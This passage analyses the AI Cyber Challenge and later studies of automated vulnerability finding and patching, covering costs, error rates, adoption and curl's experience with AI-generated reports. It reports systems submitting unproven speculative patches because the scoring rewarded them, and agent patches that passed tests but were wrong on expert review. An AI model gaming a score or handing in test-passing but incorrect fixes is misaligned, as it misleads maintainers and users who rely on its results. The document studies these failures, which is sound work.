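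Without a crash to replay, the system can check that the patched program builds and passes its tests, but not that the patch fixes anything, and the supposed flaw may not exist. The three teams therefore held these speculative patches back in case they found a proof of the flaw. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its earlier patches had done. The Fuzzing Brain system waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. Trail of Bits reported, based on interviews given before the code was public, that Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof.

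The scoring formula favored submitting speculative patches. In the earlier example, the system had three correct submissions, the proof, the patch and the bundle, worth 9.38 points. Two wrong speculative patches would have reduced this by only 0.24 points, while a correct patch for a second flaw would have added about 3 even at the deadline. Submitting the pair would therefore have raised the score on average if the chance that one of them was right was more than about one in thirteen. If a system had no other points on a challenge, wrong patches did not lower its score.

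Maintainers would not accept those odds. They would have to read every speculative patch and check whether the flaw was real, and a dozen false reports for each useful one would soon exhaust a volunteer. Still, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for real, previously unknown flaws in Java projects, and three of them came without a proof.

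## Finding compared with fixing in the AI Cyber Challenge results

Together, the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, so early reports such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gave the shares as 77% found and 61% patched. The organisers later reviewed their list and cut the total to 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected shares, 86% found and 68% patched. The old total still circulates, including in a DARPA podcast.

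The corrected announcement wrongly gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched. They patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, or 80%. The 68% is based on all the planted flaws, including those that no team found.

DARPA (2024) reported the semifinal's results. Carney, who managed the programme at DARPA, presented them alongside the final's results in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The table uses the corrected total for the final.

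| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patches per flaw found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Most of the increase in patched flaws from the semifinal to the final came from finding more flaws. At the semifinal's overall rate, the teams would have patched about 16 of the 63 flaws in the final, but they patched 43. If they had found the same 54 flaws but patched only 68% of them, as in the semifinal, they would have patched about 37. Better finding therefore accounts for about 21 of the 27 extra patches, and better patching for the other six. With so few flaws in the semifinal, the rise from 68% to 80% in the share of found flaws that were patched could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3).

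The comparison between the two rounds is rough because they used different software and the semifinal gave credit for a patch only if the same team had first proved the flaw. Nearly 40 systems together found the semifinal's 22 flaws, while only seven systems competed in the final, so the typical system probably improved more than the totals suggest.

### One system's record

A pooled total counts every flaw that at least one system found, so it is higher than any one system's result. The next table gives the results by team. The patch and proof counts are the submission counts in Zhang and colleagues multiplied by their accuracy rates. These counts leave out duplicates and may include some submissions for real flaws.

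| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Incorrect patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 6 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 5 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 43 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 46 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 1 | $39,800 |
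| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $7,800 |

Even the winner, Atlantis, fixed no more than about half of the planted flaws. A software project running only one of these systems should expect a fix rate closer to half than to 68%.

The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as the winner but had only three correct patches. It blames most of the lost patch points on a bug in the code that submitted its work. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how well its system could write patches.

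Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to such breakdowns. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Atlantis scored in all of them. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' scores levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. A third-phase challenge based on Wireshark, the network analyser, probably triggered this. Its compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. Theori's system was also still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase.

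Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. After that, the system produced nothing except more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Atlantis, the winning system, failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office documents, while still reporting that it was running.

The score curves are good evidence that several systems stopped working properly, but the causes are less certain because teams uploaded only part of their activity records. Nobody can calculate how many points the stalled systems would otherwise have earned. Some of the study's authors built Atlantis and had reason to credit its design for the win, which makes their conclusion that much of its lead came from rivals' breakdowns more credible.

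Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because it lost fewer points for wrong submissions. Theori lost 16.3 points to accuracy penalties and Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Without the penalties, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0.

Breakdowns in the teams' systems also affect the comparison between finding and fixing. Several teams found flaws in Apache POI, but none fixed any of the seven planted there. The system that produced the largest number of correct patches had failed on that project. Some of the shortfall in patches is therefore due to unreliable systems rather than the difficulty of repair.

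### Real flaws in the contest code

The systems did worse at patching real flaws. At the announcement, DARPA counted 18 previously unknown flaws, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. The teams had patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. The maintainers of systemd had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects and said 12 of the flaws had been patched. A daily.dev summary of a later Open Source Security Foundation post gives 27 confirmed flaws. None of these sources explains the differences, although DARPA was still reporting the flaws to maintainers at the time of the announcement.

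By the later count, the teams patched 48% of the real flaws they found, compared with 80% of the planted ones. Results on planted flaws may therefore overstate how well the systems would repair real ones, though these percentages are based on small numbers of flaws.

Many of the real flaws were also less serious than the word "vulnerability" suggests. Of the ten C flaws in the later list, four were arithmetic overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its allotted space, and two were buffer overflows like the one in the clinic's image server. Most of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or call itself too many times, which would normally stop the program without letting an attacker take it over.

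### What the $152 figure measures

DARPA announced an average cost of about $152 per competition task. It contrasted this with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a task means one challenge attempted by one team, the $152 figure cannot be right, because seven teams attempting 53 challenges makes 371 tasks, and the average would be about $970.

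Carney defined the $152 as the cost per "task success", meaning a proof, a patch, an assessment of an alert or a bundle. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Language models accounted for $82,000 of that, and counting only this spending would imply about 540 successes.

Zhang and colleagues give almost the same spending figures, $355,500 in total and $78,800 for models. They list 590 counted submissions, about 430 of them correct. Neither number matches exactly, but 540 is much closer, so DARPA may have divided only the cost of the models.

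However, the study's counts exclude duplicates, and Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 duplicate proofs. If DARPA counted every valid duplicate as a success, the total could have reached 2,360. The published sources do not show which calculation DARPA used.

Total spending came to about $830 for each of the roughly 430 distinct correct submissions and about $3,600 for each of the 99 correct patches, including the cost of finding the flaws. Theori had the lowest figure per patch, about $1,600, which fits the award Carney gave it for spending the least per flaw patched.

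These figures cover only the scored round. The scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), also allowed each team $100,000 of cloud computing for development, and the teams' engineers worked on their systems for up to two years. The price of a bug bounty includes the finder's labour, so DARPA's comparison understates the relative cost of the automated systems.

### Plain fuzzing on the planted flaws

To learn how much the finalists' elaborate designs had added, Zhang and colleagues tested simpler tools in the laboratory on the same flaws. To find the flaws, they used plain parallel fuzzing, in which many fuzzers test the same program and share useful inputs. This method used no language models and triggered 34 of the 63 flaws.

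This total is high partly because the organisers made most of the flaws in two projects, systemd and shadowsocks-libev, easy for fuzzers to find. They wanted those challenges to test patching and duplicate detection.

The finalists found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed. By subtraction, fuzzing found two that no finalist did, and seven were found by neither. Zhang and colleagues credit the 22 mainly to language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Triggering some of these flaws required a valid PDF or spreadsheet with particular contents. Others could be reached only with correctly compressed or encoded data, which random changes seldom produce.

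Of the 22 flaws that the seven systems found and fuzzing had missed, 15 were in delta scans, where the systems knew which code had changed, and only seven were in searches of whole projects. Language models therefore helped most when the organisers had narrowed the search.

Some of the flaws that no one found were easy to recognise in the code. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, calls the flaws planted in it "rather straight forward" in daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025). In one, the code copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking its length, the same mistake as in the clinic's server. Three others were nearly identical errors in made-up network protocols, where the code used an empty memory address.

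The finalists triggered only one of these three errors. To reach the other two, an input had to pass through calculations such as encryption, and the models kept getting the calculations wrong. A person reading the code could have deleted the faulty line without triggering the error. Proving that this kind of flaw existed was harder than fixing it, and the contest's totals include it as a failure to find.

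### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

For patching, Zhang and colleagues tested two agents that worked outside a full cyber reasoning system. One was MultiRetrieval, a patching agent from Atlantis. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They gave both agents a crash input for each of the 63 flaws, including those no finalist had found. They tested the resulting patches automatically, then had security experts review the ones that passed.

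| Agent | Flaws with a passing patch | Correct on review | Wrong on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (46% of passing patches) |
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38% of passing patches) |

MultiRetrieval passed the automatic tests on 90% of the flaws but correctly fixed only 49%. The other agent passed on 84% and correctly fixed 52%. Judging by the tests alone would have overstated how many flaws both agents fixed and ranked them in the wrong order.

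Together, the two agents correctly fixed 36 flaws, including nine that no finalist had fixed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the finalists' failure to fix these nine to contest conditions rather than poor patching ability. Some systems had not found the flaw, so they never tried to fix it. In one Wireshark challenge, building the program took most of the 30 minutes that Atlantis allowed for each flaw. MultiRetrieval could fix that flaw when it had enough time.

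The finalists in turn fixed 16 flaws that neither agent could. In all, automatic systems fixed 52 of the 63 flaws. For seven of the other 11, no system produced even a patch that passed the tests. All seven were in Java programs, and four were infinite loops, which are hard to repair automatically because a program that never finishes gives no crash report pointing to the faulty code.

### A broken link in an archive

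One of the wrong patches was for Apache Commons Compress, a library that unpacks archives such as zip files. An archive can contain symbolic links, small files that point to other files. The planted flaw let an attacker use such a link to reach files outside the folder where the user was unpacking the archive.

Suppose the clinic unpacks an archive into a folder called *scans*. A malicious archive might contain a link called *images* that points to the clinic's private records, followed by a file to be saved inside *images*. The library would follow the link and write the attacker's file among the records.

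A correct patch works out where each link leads, rejects any that lead outside *scans*, and keeps harmless links unchanged. The wrong patch also worked out where each link led, but then replaced the link's relative address with a full one. A link that had meant "the file *march* in this folder" became "the file *march* in the folder *scans* on this particular disk".

The patch stopped the attack, and every link still worked right after unpacking, so the tests passed. But if the clinic later moved the *scans* folder to another computer, its links would point to locations that didn't exist there. If the clinic only copied the folder, the copied links would still lead to the original files, and staff might open an outdated scan without noticing.

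Other wrong patches left the security flaw in place. In one Wireshark challenge, the program used a length stated in a network packet to decide how much memory to handle, but an attacker could set that length to any number. Many agents added a check that relied on the same length, so an attacker could still get around it.

Some patches also created new faults. One patch for shadowsocks-libev added an instruction that made part of the encoding code unreachable. Another, for systemd, removed a command that released memory, so the program would gradually use more of it.

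### Error rates in the contest

The more accurate finalists had a smaller share of semantically incorrect patches than the two laboratory agents. Zhang and colleagues put that share at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. Both teams tested their patches on more than one crash input and used language models to examine failed attempts or judge the results.

These rates come from six wrong patches out of 37 and five out of 24, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 8% to 31% and 9% to 41%. The comparison with the laboratory also favours the finalists, because they submitted patches mostly for flaws they had triggered, while the agents had to attempt all 63. The finalists' rates also come from the contest's own scoring, which may have missed errors that the laboratory reviewers would have caught.

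None of Shellphish's 11 patches was wrong. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped. But with so few patches, a true error rate as high as 24% could still produce a perfect record.

Across all seven teams, 99 of the 202 counted patches were correct. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103 incorrect ones, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two teams' systems generated many patches at once without filtering out repeats. The 51% error rate therefore reflects submission strategy as well as the quality of individual patches.

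### Coding agents in 2026

Newer agents make fewer mistakes. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta repeated the laboratory test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of coding agents and models, all current in February 2026. Each agent received the code, a crash input and the crash report. It had three attempts at each flaw and saw the error messages after a failure. Team members then reviewed the results by hand.

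| Set-up | Flaws correctly fixed | Wrong share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | 33 (52%) | 38% |
| Weakest set-up, 2026 | about 36 (57%) | about 40% |
| Best set-ups, 2026 | about 45 (71%) | about 20% |

The lowest error rate fell by almost half in about a year, but the weakest set-up was no more reliable than Claude Code had been in 2025. The reviewers found 145 wrong patches across the ten set-ups. Since each set-up fixed between about 36 and 45 flaws, roughly a quarter of passing patches were wrong, down from 38% and 46% in the earlier test.

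Each 2026 set-up ran only once, whereas the 2025 figures combine three runs, so small differences mean little. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 clearly improved the results, while changing the software around the same model usually made a difference of only a few patches. Much newer models have appeared since February, so the current error rate may be lower still.

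Team Atlanta also sorted the wrong patches by type of fault. Some patches had more than one fault, so the counts add up to more than 145.

| Fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke a function | 55 | A new check made the program skip later steps it still needed |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | A larger buffer hid an off-by-one error in a calculation |
| Left the check too weak | 28 | A size limit still allowed huge requests for memory |
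| Misused existing code | 15 | A check relied on a length the attacker controlled |
| Chose the wrong kind of defence | 15 | A patch restricted a dangerous feature that it should have disabled |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable patch had imperfections |

About 60% of these faults could leave the flaw at least partly in place. The most common single fault was breaking a working function, which might not help an attacker but would give maintainers a good reason to distrust automatic patches.

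Another 2026 study using AIxCC flaws, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), provides less information about errors. It tested agents on 19 Java flaws, giving them a crash input and the code change that had introduced each flaw. Claude Code produced passing patches for 16 flaws, compared with 13 for the best purpose-built system.

Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, without expert review. At the error rates Team Atlanta found, only about 10 to 13 of Claude Code's 16 patches would be correct. The experiment is better evidence that a general coding agent can match specialised designs, although the agent used considerably more computing.

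*PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026), which introduced a set of patching tasks in September 2026, reports that testing patches only against a known exploit inflated success rates by an average factor of 1.83. Roughly 45% of the patches that passed would therefore have failed fuller checks. The AIxCC re-runs also used functional tests, which remove some bad patches before the experts see them, so this figure does not show that error rates have risen again.

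Vaughan adds that about a quarter of the fixes in PatchBench were developers' patches that the models had memorised. Memorisation should be less of a problem with the AIxCC flaws, because the organisers wrote most of them from scratch.

Competitors produced most of this evidence on patch quality. They co-wrote the main study, and one of its two agents belonged to the winning team. Team Atlanta ran the 2026 repeat, and Xu and colleagues include members of Fuzzing Brain. The competitors had little reason to exaggerate error rates that reflect badly on their own field, but outsiders have not yet repeated the reviews.

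### Why a patch is harder to check than an exploit

One successful run is enough to confirm a proof of vulnerability, whether it is a crash input from AIxCC or an exploit from 2016.

A correct patch has to meet two conditions that apply to every possible input:

1. No input can still trigger the flaw.
2. Every legitimate input still produces the result the developers intended.

Testing can show that a patch breaks one of these conditions, but no practical number of tests can show that it meets them all. Even for the clinic's simple image server, there are about 10^154 possible 64-byte names, so testers have to choose a few and hope the rest behave the same way.

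Another problem with the second condition is that developers rarely write down everything they intend. The faulty archive patch passed because no test checked that harmless links kept their relative addresses. In the 2026 experiment, reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a patch was correct even after reading it closely.

Checking a proof is not always simple either. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run. Some systems ran the input once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof, whereas the organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Such mistakes waste a discovery, but a wrong patch that passes its tests can leave users exposed to a flaw they believe is gone.

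About 93% of the finalists' proofs were correct, compared with 82% of their patches. These figures leave out Theori and Fuzzing Brain, whose bursts of bad submissions distort the average. The systems could confirm a crash themselves before submitting it, but they had no equally reliable way to confirm a repair.

This gives automated attackers an advantage that the totals of 54 and 43 do not reflect. An attacker can have a machine try thousands of inputs and keep whatever works, but a defender who does the same with patches will keep some that pass the tests and are still wrong. However, a crash is only part of an attack, and in 2016 Mechanical Phish could turn fewer than half of its exploitable crashes into working exploits.

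Defenders can reduce the error rate by comparing patches. Team Atlanta had several agents repair the same flaw, then asked another agent to choose among the patches that had passed. The chosen patches were correct at least as often as those of the best single agent, and usually more often. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more did not reliably help. Team Atlanta suggest that a clean repair is easier to recognize next to one that only hides the crash.

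The selecting agent could still choose a wrong patch, and only expert review showed how often it did. For the 2026 experiment, Team Atlanta read all 630 patches by hand, and a second person checked 456 of them. Few volunteer maintainers could review automatic patches that carefully.

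## Using contest systems on real software

Before using one of the 2016 machines on ordinary software, its builders had to make it work outside DECREE, the contest's simplified operating system. Ordinary programs open files, load outside libraries and run threads, so a symbolic executor must model many more system calls.

ForAllSecure received many enquiries about Mayhem after the system won the Cyber Grand Challenge. Most concerned software the company could not discuss publicly, so it also tested open-source programs and published the results. In small trials, it found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and another in a web server called sthttpd. One of its engineers then chose a harder target, objdump, which displays the contents of compiled programs. Mayhem searched objdump for about 60 hours on a single workstation.

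The engineer lists 12 flaws in objdump and the library it uses. Three corrupted memory and might have let an attacker run code, eight could expose the contents of memory, and one only crashed the program. Other people had recently fuzzed the library heavily, and their reports of new flaws had become less frequent. This suggests that Mayhem's symbolic execution reached code that fuzzing alone had missed, though a plain fuzzer running for the same 60 hours would have been a fairer comparison. Objdump was also a convenient program to start with because it reads one file and prints a description, so it needs little more from the operating system than a DECREE program did.

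People did all the repair work. Each morning the engineer sorted the crashes and reported the new flaws. The library's maintainer wrote the fixes, some of which corrected the same mistake throughout the code. Mayhem then searched the repaired version. ForAllSecure's account does not mention the part of Mayhem that rewrote programs during the contest. A maintainer with the source code would have little use for a patched copy of the compiled program.

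As of January 2017, Team Shellphish believed it was still the only finalist to have published its whole system, Mechanical Phish. The system used angr, an open-source framework from the team's university laboratory, for symbolic execution, and the team had improved angr considerably while preparing for the contest. Because angr was open source, anyone who analysed compiled programs could use it without the rest of Mechanical Phish.

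### Seven public systems that few people could run

Five of the seven AIxCC finalists had released their systems when the results came out, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, and the other two released theirs later. More than six months after the results, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven systems and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams".

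The main obstacle was that each team had built its system for the cloud servers DARPA provided, and that contest environment no longer existed. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines and about 46 terabytes of storage. While running, it also added or removed servers through Microsoft's cloud service, so users could not simply move it to another computer.

The systems' parts were also hard to separate. Combining one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent meant rebuilding one of them inside the other team's system. Each team had also written its own software for common tasks, such as limiting spending on language models and rebuilding patched programs, so all seven teams would have to update their code separately whenever a model supplier changed its service.

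"Largely unusable" is a little harsh. Four of the teams later published either a version that ran on one machine or instructions for setting one up. DARPA highlighted Trail of Bits' version of Buttercup, which runs on a laptop. Most of the researchers who made the criticism worked at Georgia Tech, the home of Atlantis, and were introducing their own remedy. But Atlantis was one of the three systems with no local version, so the criticism also applied to their own work.

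OSS-CRS is a framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer. It gives each system a fixed share of the processor and memory and a spending limit for language models, and it lets systems exchange inputs, crashes and patches through shared folders. It accepts any project in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which covers more than 1,000 projects.

Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's flaw-finding programs into the framework, which took a little over eight working days in total. They replaced the cloud controls and the code that sent results to DARPA, and left out the symbolic executor, which had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest. The main fuzzers and agents needed few changes. They did not move Atlantis's own patching agents, so they added a new patching tool based on Claude Code.

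They then tested eight open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 to nearly two million lines of code. Each search could use 16 processor cores, 24 hours and $50 of language-model services. In the contest, Atlantis's builders had planned on about 1,500 cores for a full scan.

The searches found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. If each project took only one search, the models cost at most $400, or $40 per bug. A model also wrote patches, which the researchers read before sending them to the maintainers. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet responded to the reports of the other six.

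These results show that Atlantis's methods can find real bugs on a small budget, but Chin and colleagues give no results for plain fuzzing on the same eight projects, so it is unclear how much the methods add. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports a more encouraging response from maintainers in a later count. The team had used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight. The Open Source Security Foundation has since announced OSS-CRS as one of its early-stage projects.

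### What became of the real flaws in the final

Reporting real flaws was simple after the semifinal because there was only one to report. Team Atlanta's system had found a bug in SQLite, a widely used database, and the team reported it in the usual way. A message on the Openwall mailing list (2024) confirms that the SQLite developers fixed it.

The final produced many more candidate flaws, and the organisers did not want to send maintainers doubtful reports. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which works on open-source security, and the fund hired the company Ada Logics to reproduce each flaw first. Ada Logics confirmed 27 after several rounds of tests. Zhang and colleagues explain that the details then stayed private until a fix was available or a standard 90 days had passed.

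Even so, the maintainers did not consider some of these confirmed bugs to be security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, the library for Office documents, warn users that opening a file may trigger any type of exception, the error signal that normally stops a Java program. They therefore expect some documents to trigger exceptions, but a system could earn full points in AIxCC for some bugs of this sort. Woeste suggests that future systems read a project's documentation before deciding whether to report a bug.

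The projects had already fixed other flaws before Ada Logics reached them. Woeste thinks this happened because the AIxCC teams had sent their harnesses to the projects early, and those harnesses led the projects to the same bugs. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27, but the maintainers had not yet fixed it.

Woeste does not say how many of the 27 the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, or how many of the finalists' patches they merged. The finalists produced 12 patches for real flaws, but the maintainers may not have accepted all of them.

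### Prizes for adoption

When DARPA announced the winners, it set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a maximum of $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000. That is exactly $10,000 per flaw, which is odd because the limit was per project, though several teams may have collected prizes for the same project.

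Fuzzing Brain, the team that came fourth, has published a full list of what it found after the contest. It began running its system on popular open-source projects in October 2025, and by February 2026 it had counted 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36.

The list includes some very minor bugs. Six are flaws the team found in the printing system CUPS. All six were fixed, but judging by their names, two were in test harnesses and not in the printing software. The team says that under 5% of its reports are false, but that figure depends on its own checks, since maintainers had not yet confirmed 19 of the 62 bugs.

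Outside open source, adoption has been slow. Tyler Nighswander, who worked on Mayhem and is now at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission.

Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, in partnership with the US health department. But the software in these devices is usually available only in compiled form, like the software in the 2016 contest. Language models handle compiled code badly, and the company had to build an entirely new system for it.

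### What DARPA supplied and a project may lack

The teams also had to change their systems because DARPA had done much of the preparation in the contest. A maintainer who wants to use one of these systems has to do that preparation or find someone else to do it.

| | In the AIxCC final | In an ordinary project |
|---|---|---|
| Harnesses | Supplied for every scored challenge | Often missing, so somebody has to write them |
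| Build | A working build in the OSS-Fuzz format | May need tools or settings that the system does not expect |
| Tests | Functional tests to check each patch | Whatever tests the developers have written |
| Budget | Hundreds of dollars per challenge | Often one computer and very little money |
| Checking | Organisers judged every submission | Maintainers judge every report |

Missing harnesses are probably the biggest gap. OSS-CRS needs at least one harness before it can start, so it can't help a project that has none. Fuzzing Brain has a language model read the project's code and write harnesses, then runs them for 20 hours or more. This lets the team test many projects quickly, but it can also produce false reports, because a badly written harness can crash a program in a way that no real user could. The team therefore checks that each harness uses the program correctly before reporting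 a crash.

Even researchers who knew the systems well had trouble with builds. Chin and colleagues found that Atlantis often failed on new projects because it depended on particular tool versions or file layouts. They solved this by using each project's official OSS-Fuzz build, which works only for projects that have one.

The budget is easier to reduce, as the $50 searches show, but somebody has to enforce a spending limit. Chin and colleagues warn that a system without one can spend more than $1,000 an hour on language models. Cybersecurity Dive describes the finalists' open-source systems as far cheaper than the large AI companies' products. It quotes Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which built one of the open-source systems, warning that a company using Claude on a large codebase might spend $50,000 or more without realising it. The comparison holds only if the open-source systems and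 the commercial products find similar flaws.

### Anthropic's 5,087 reports

Since the contest, AI companies have searched open-source software for flaws on a much larger scale. Google has built Big Sleep and CodeMender to find and fix flaws, and OpenAI has a tool called Codex Security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding flaws to release to everyone. The company gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It also promised $4 million to open-source security groups.

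Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly within two months. That figure is hard to assess because it counts discoveries and not repairs. For open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows the findings of all its models through each stage. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

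| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this check | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The models produce candidate vulnerabilities faster than people can check them. Outside firms had examined only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls this review the bottleneck. The number of candidates is still growing. It stood at 23,019 in May 2026, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

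Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them. The AIxCC finalists patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because AIxCC counted a patch once it had passed the organisers' checks, while the 12% includes only fixes that maintainers have released. The 12% will also rise, because some of the reports were only days old and good fixes take time. A fairer measure would be the share fixed within, say, 90 days of a report, which cannot be calculated from the dashboard's totals.

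The dashboard does not separate patches written by AI from those written by maintainers, so it cannot show how much of the repair work Anthropic's models did. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied to the report, possibly to disagree with it.

The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real. That figure overstates how useful the findings are to maintainers, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that the project would probably never fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure. It sent 63% of its reports without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

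The dashboard also lists seven public vulnerability records for the network analyser Wireshark, which DARPA used in seven of AIxCC's 48 scored challenges. Woeste does not name Wireshark among the projects where the finalists found real flaws. Some of the seven flaws may be newer than the contest, and others may be in code that DARPA's harnesses could not reach. Still, finding 86% of the planted flaws does not mean that the systems found most of the natural ones.

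### From false reports to real ones at curl

curl, the data-transfer program that DARPA also used in the final, has the most detailed public record of what such reports do to a project. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about them often. The program has billions of installations, but only a few people handle its security reports.

In 2025 the main problem was false reports. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, wrote that in one week that December, curl received 12 reports through HackerOne, a website where outsiders report flaws, and confirmed none of them. Better reports arrived by email during the same period, but some people were using language models to write plausible nonsense in the hope of a bug bounty.

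Stenberg tried several defences, which LWN, a Linux and open-source news site, described in a report on one of his talks. A form asking whether the sender had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 curl stopped paying bounties.

Report quality then improved quickly. By spring, about 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. Nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Django and other large projects described the same change in Stenberg's online poll.

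At a rate of 15%, curl's maintainers still had to read six or seven reports for each vulnerability they confirmed. These reports were long and detailed, so a wrong one probably took more time to reject than the obviously nonsensical reports of 2025. One Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it had once received in two months, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*.

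Later that month, Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*). He was spending nearly all his time on the reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In June he apologised to contributors because the reports had kept him from reviewing their other changes to curl (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*).

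Automatic patches would solve only part of this problem. For each report, Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write a public explanation and correspond with the person who reported it. AIxCC gave a patch three times as many points as an equally fast proof because the organizers reasoned that a patch saved developers more work. At curl, writing the patch is only one of six tasks, and somebody would still have to check that an automatic patch is correct.

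Reports without patches can cause resentment. Chin and colleagues recount that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, criticised Google for sending valid bug reports and leaving volunteers to write the fixes. The maintainers called these reports "CVE slop", after the public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities.

### What curl gained

Stenberg wants to keep AI tools, which he calls significantly better at finding flaws than any earlier code analyser. Before curl's maintainers saw any results from Mythos Preview, they had searched the code with three other AI tools: AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that these led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities.

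Stenberg says this is because an AI tool can detect when a comment does not match the code. It can also identify where curl breaks the rules of the network protocols it follows, and check code written for types of computer that the maintainers do not own. The tools often suggest a patch too, but Stenberg finds that it is usually not a complete fix.

curl's maintainers use AI to review proposed changes, too. The reviewing tools regularly catch mistakes before the code reaches users, and people still review every change themselves. This resembles the delta scans in AIxCC, where language models had helped the finalists most.

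Stenberg was less impressed by Mythos Preview. Someone with access to the model ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code in May 2026 and sent the maintainers a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, hardly any of them false alarms.

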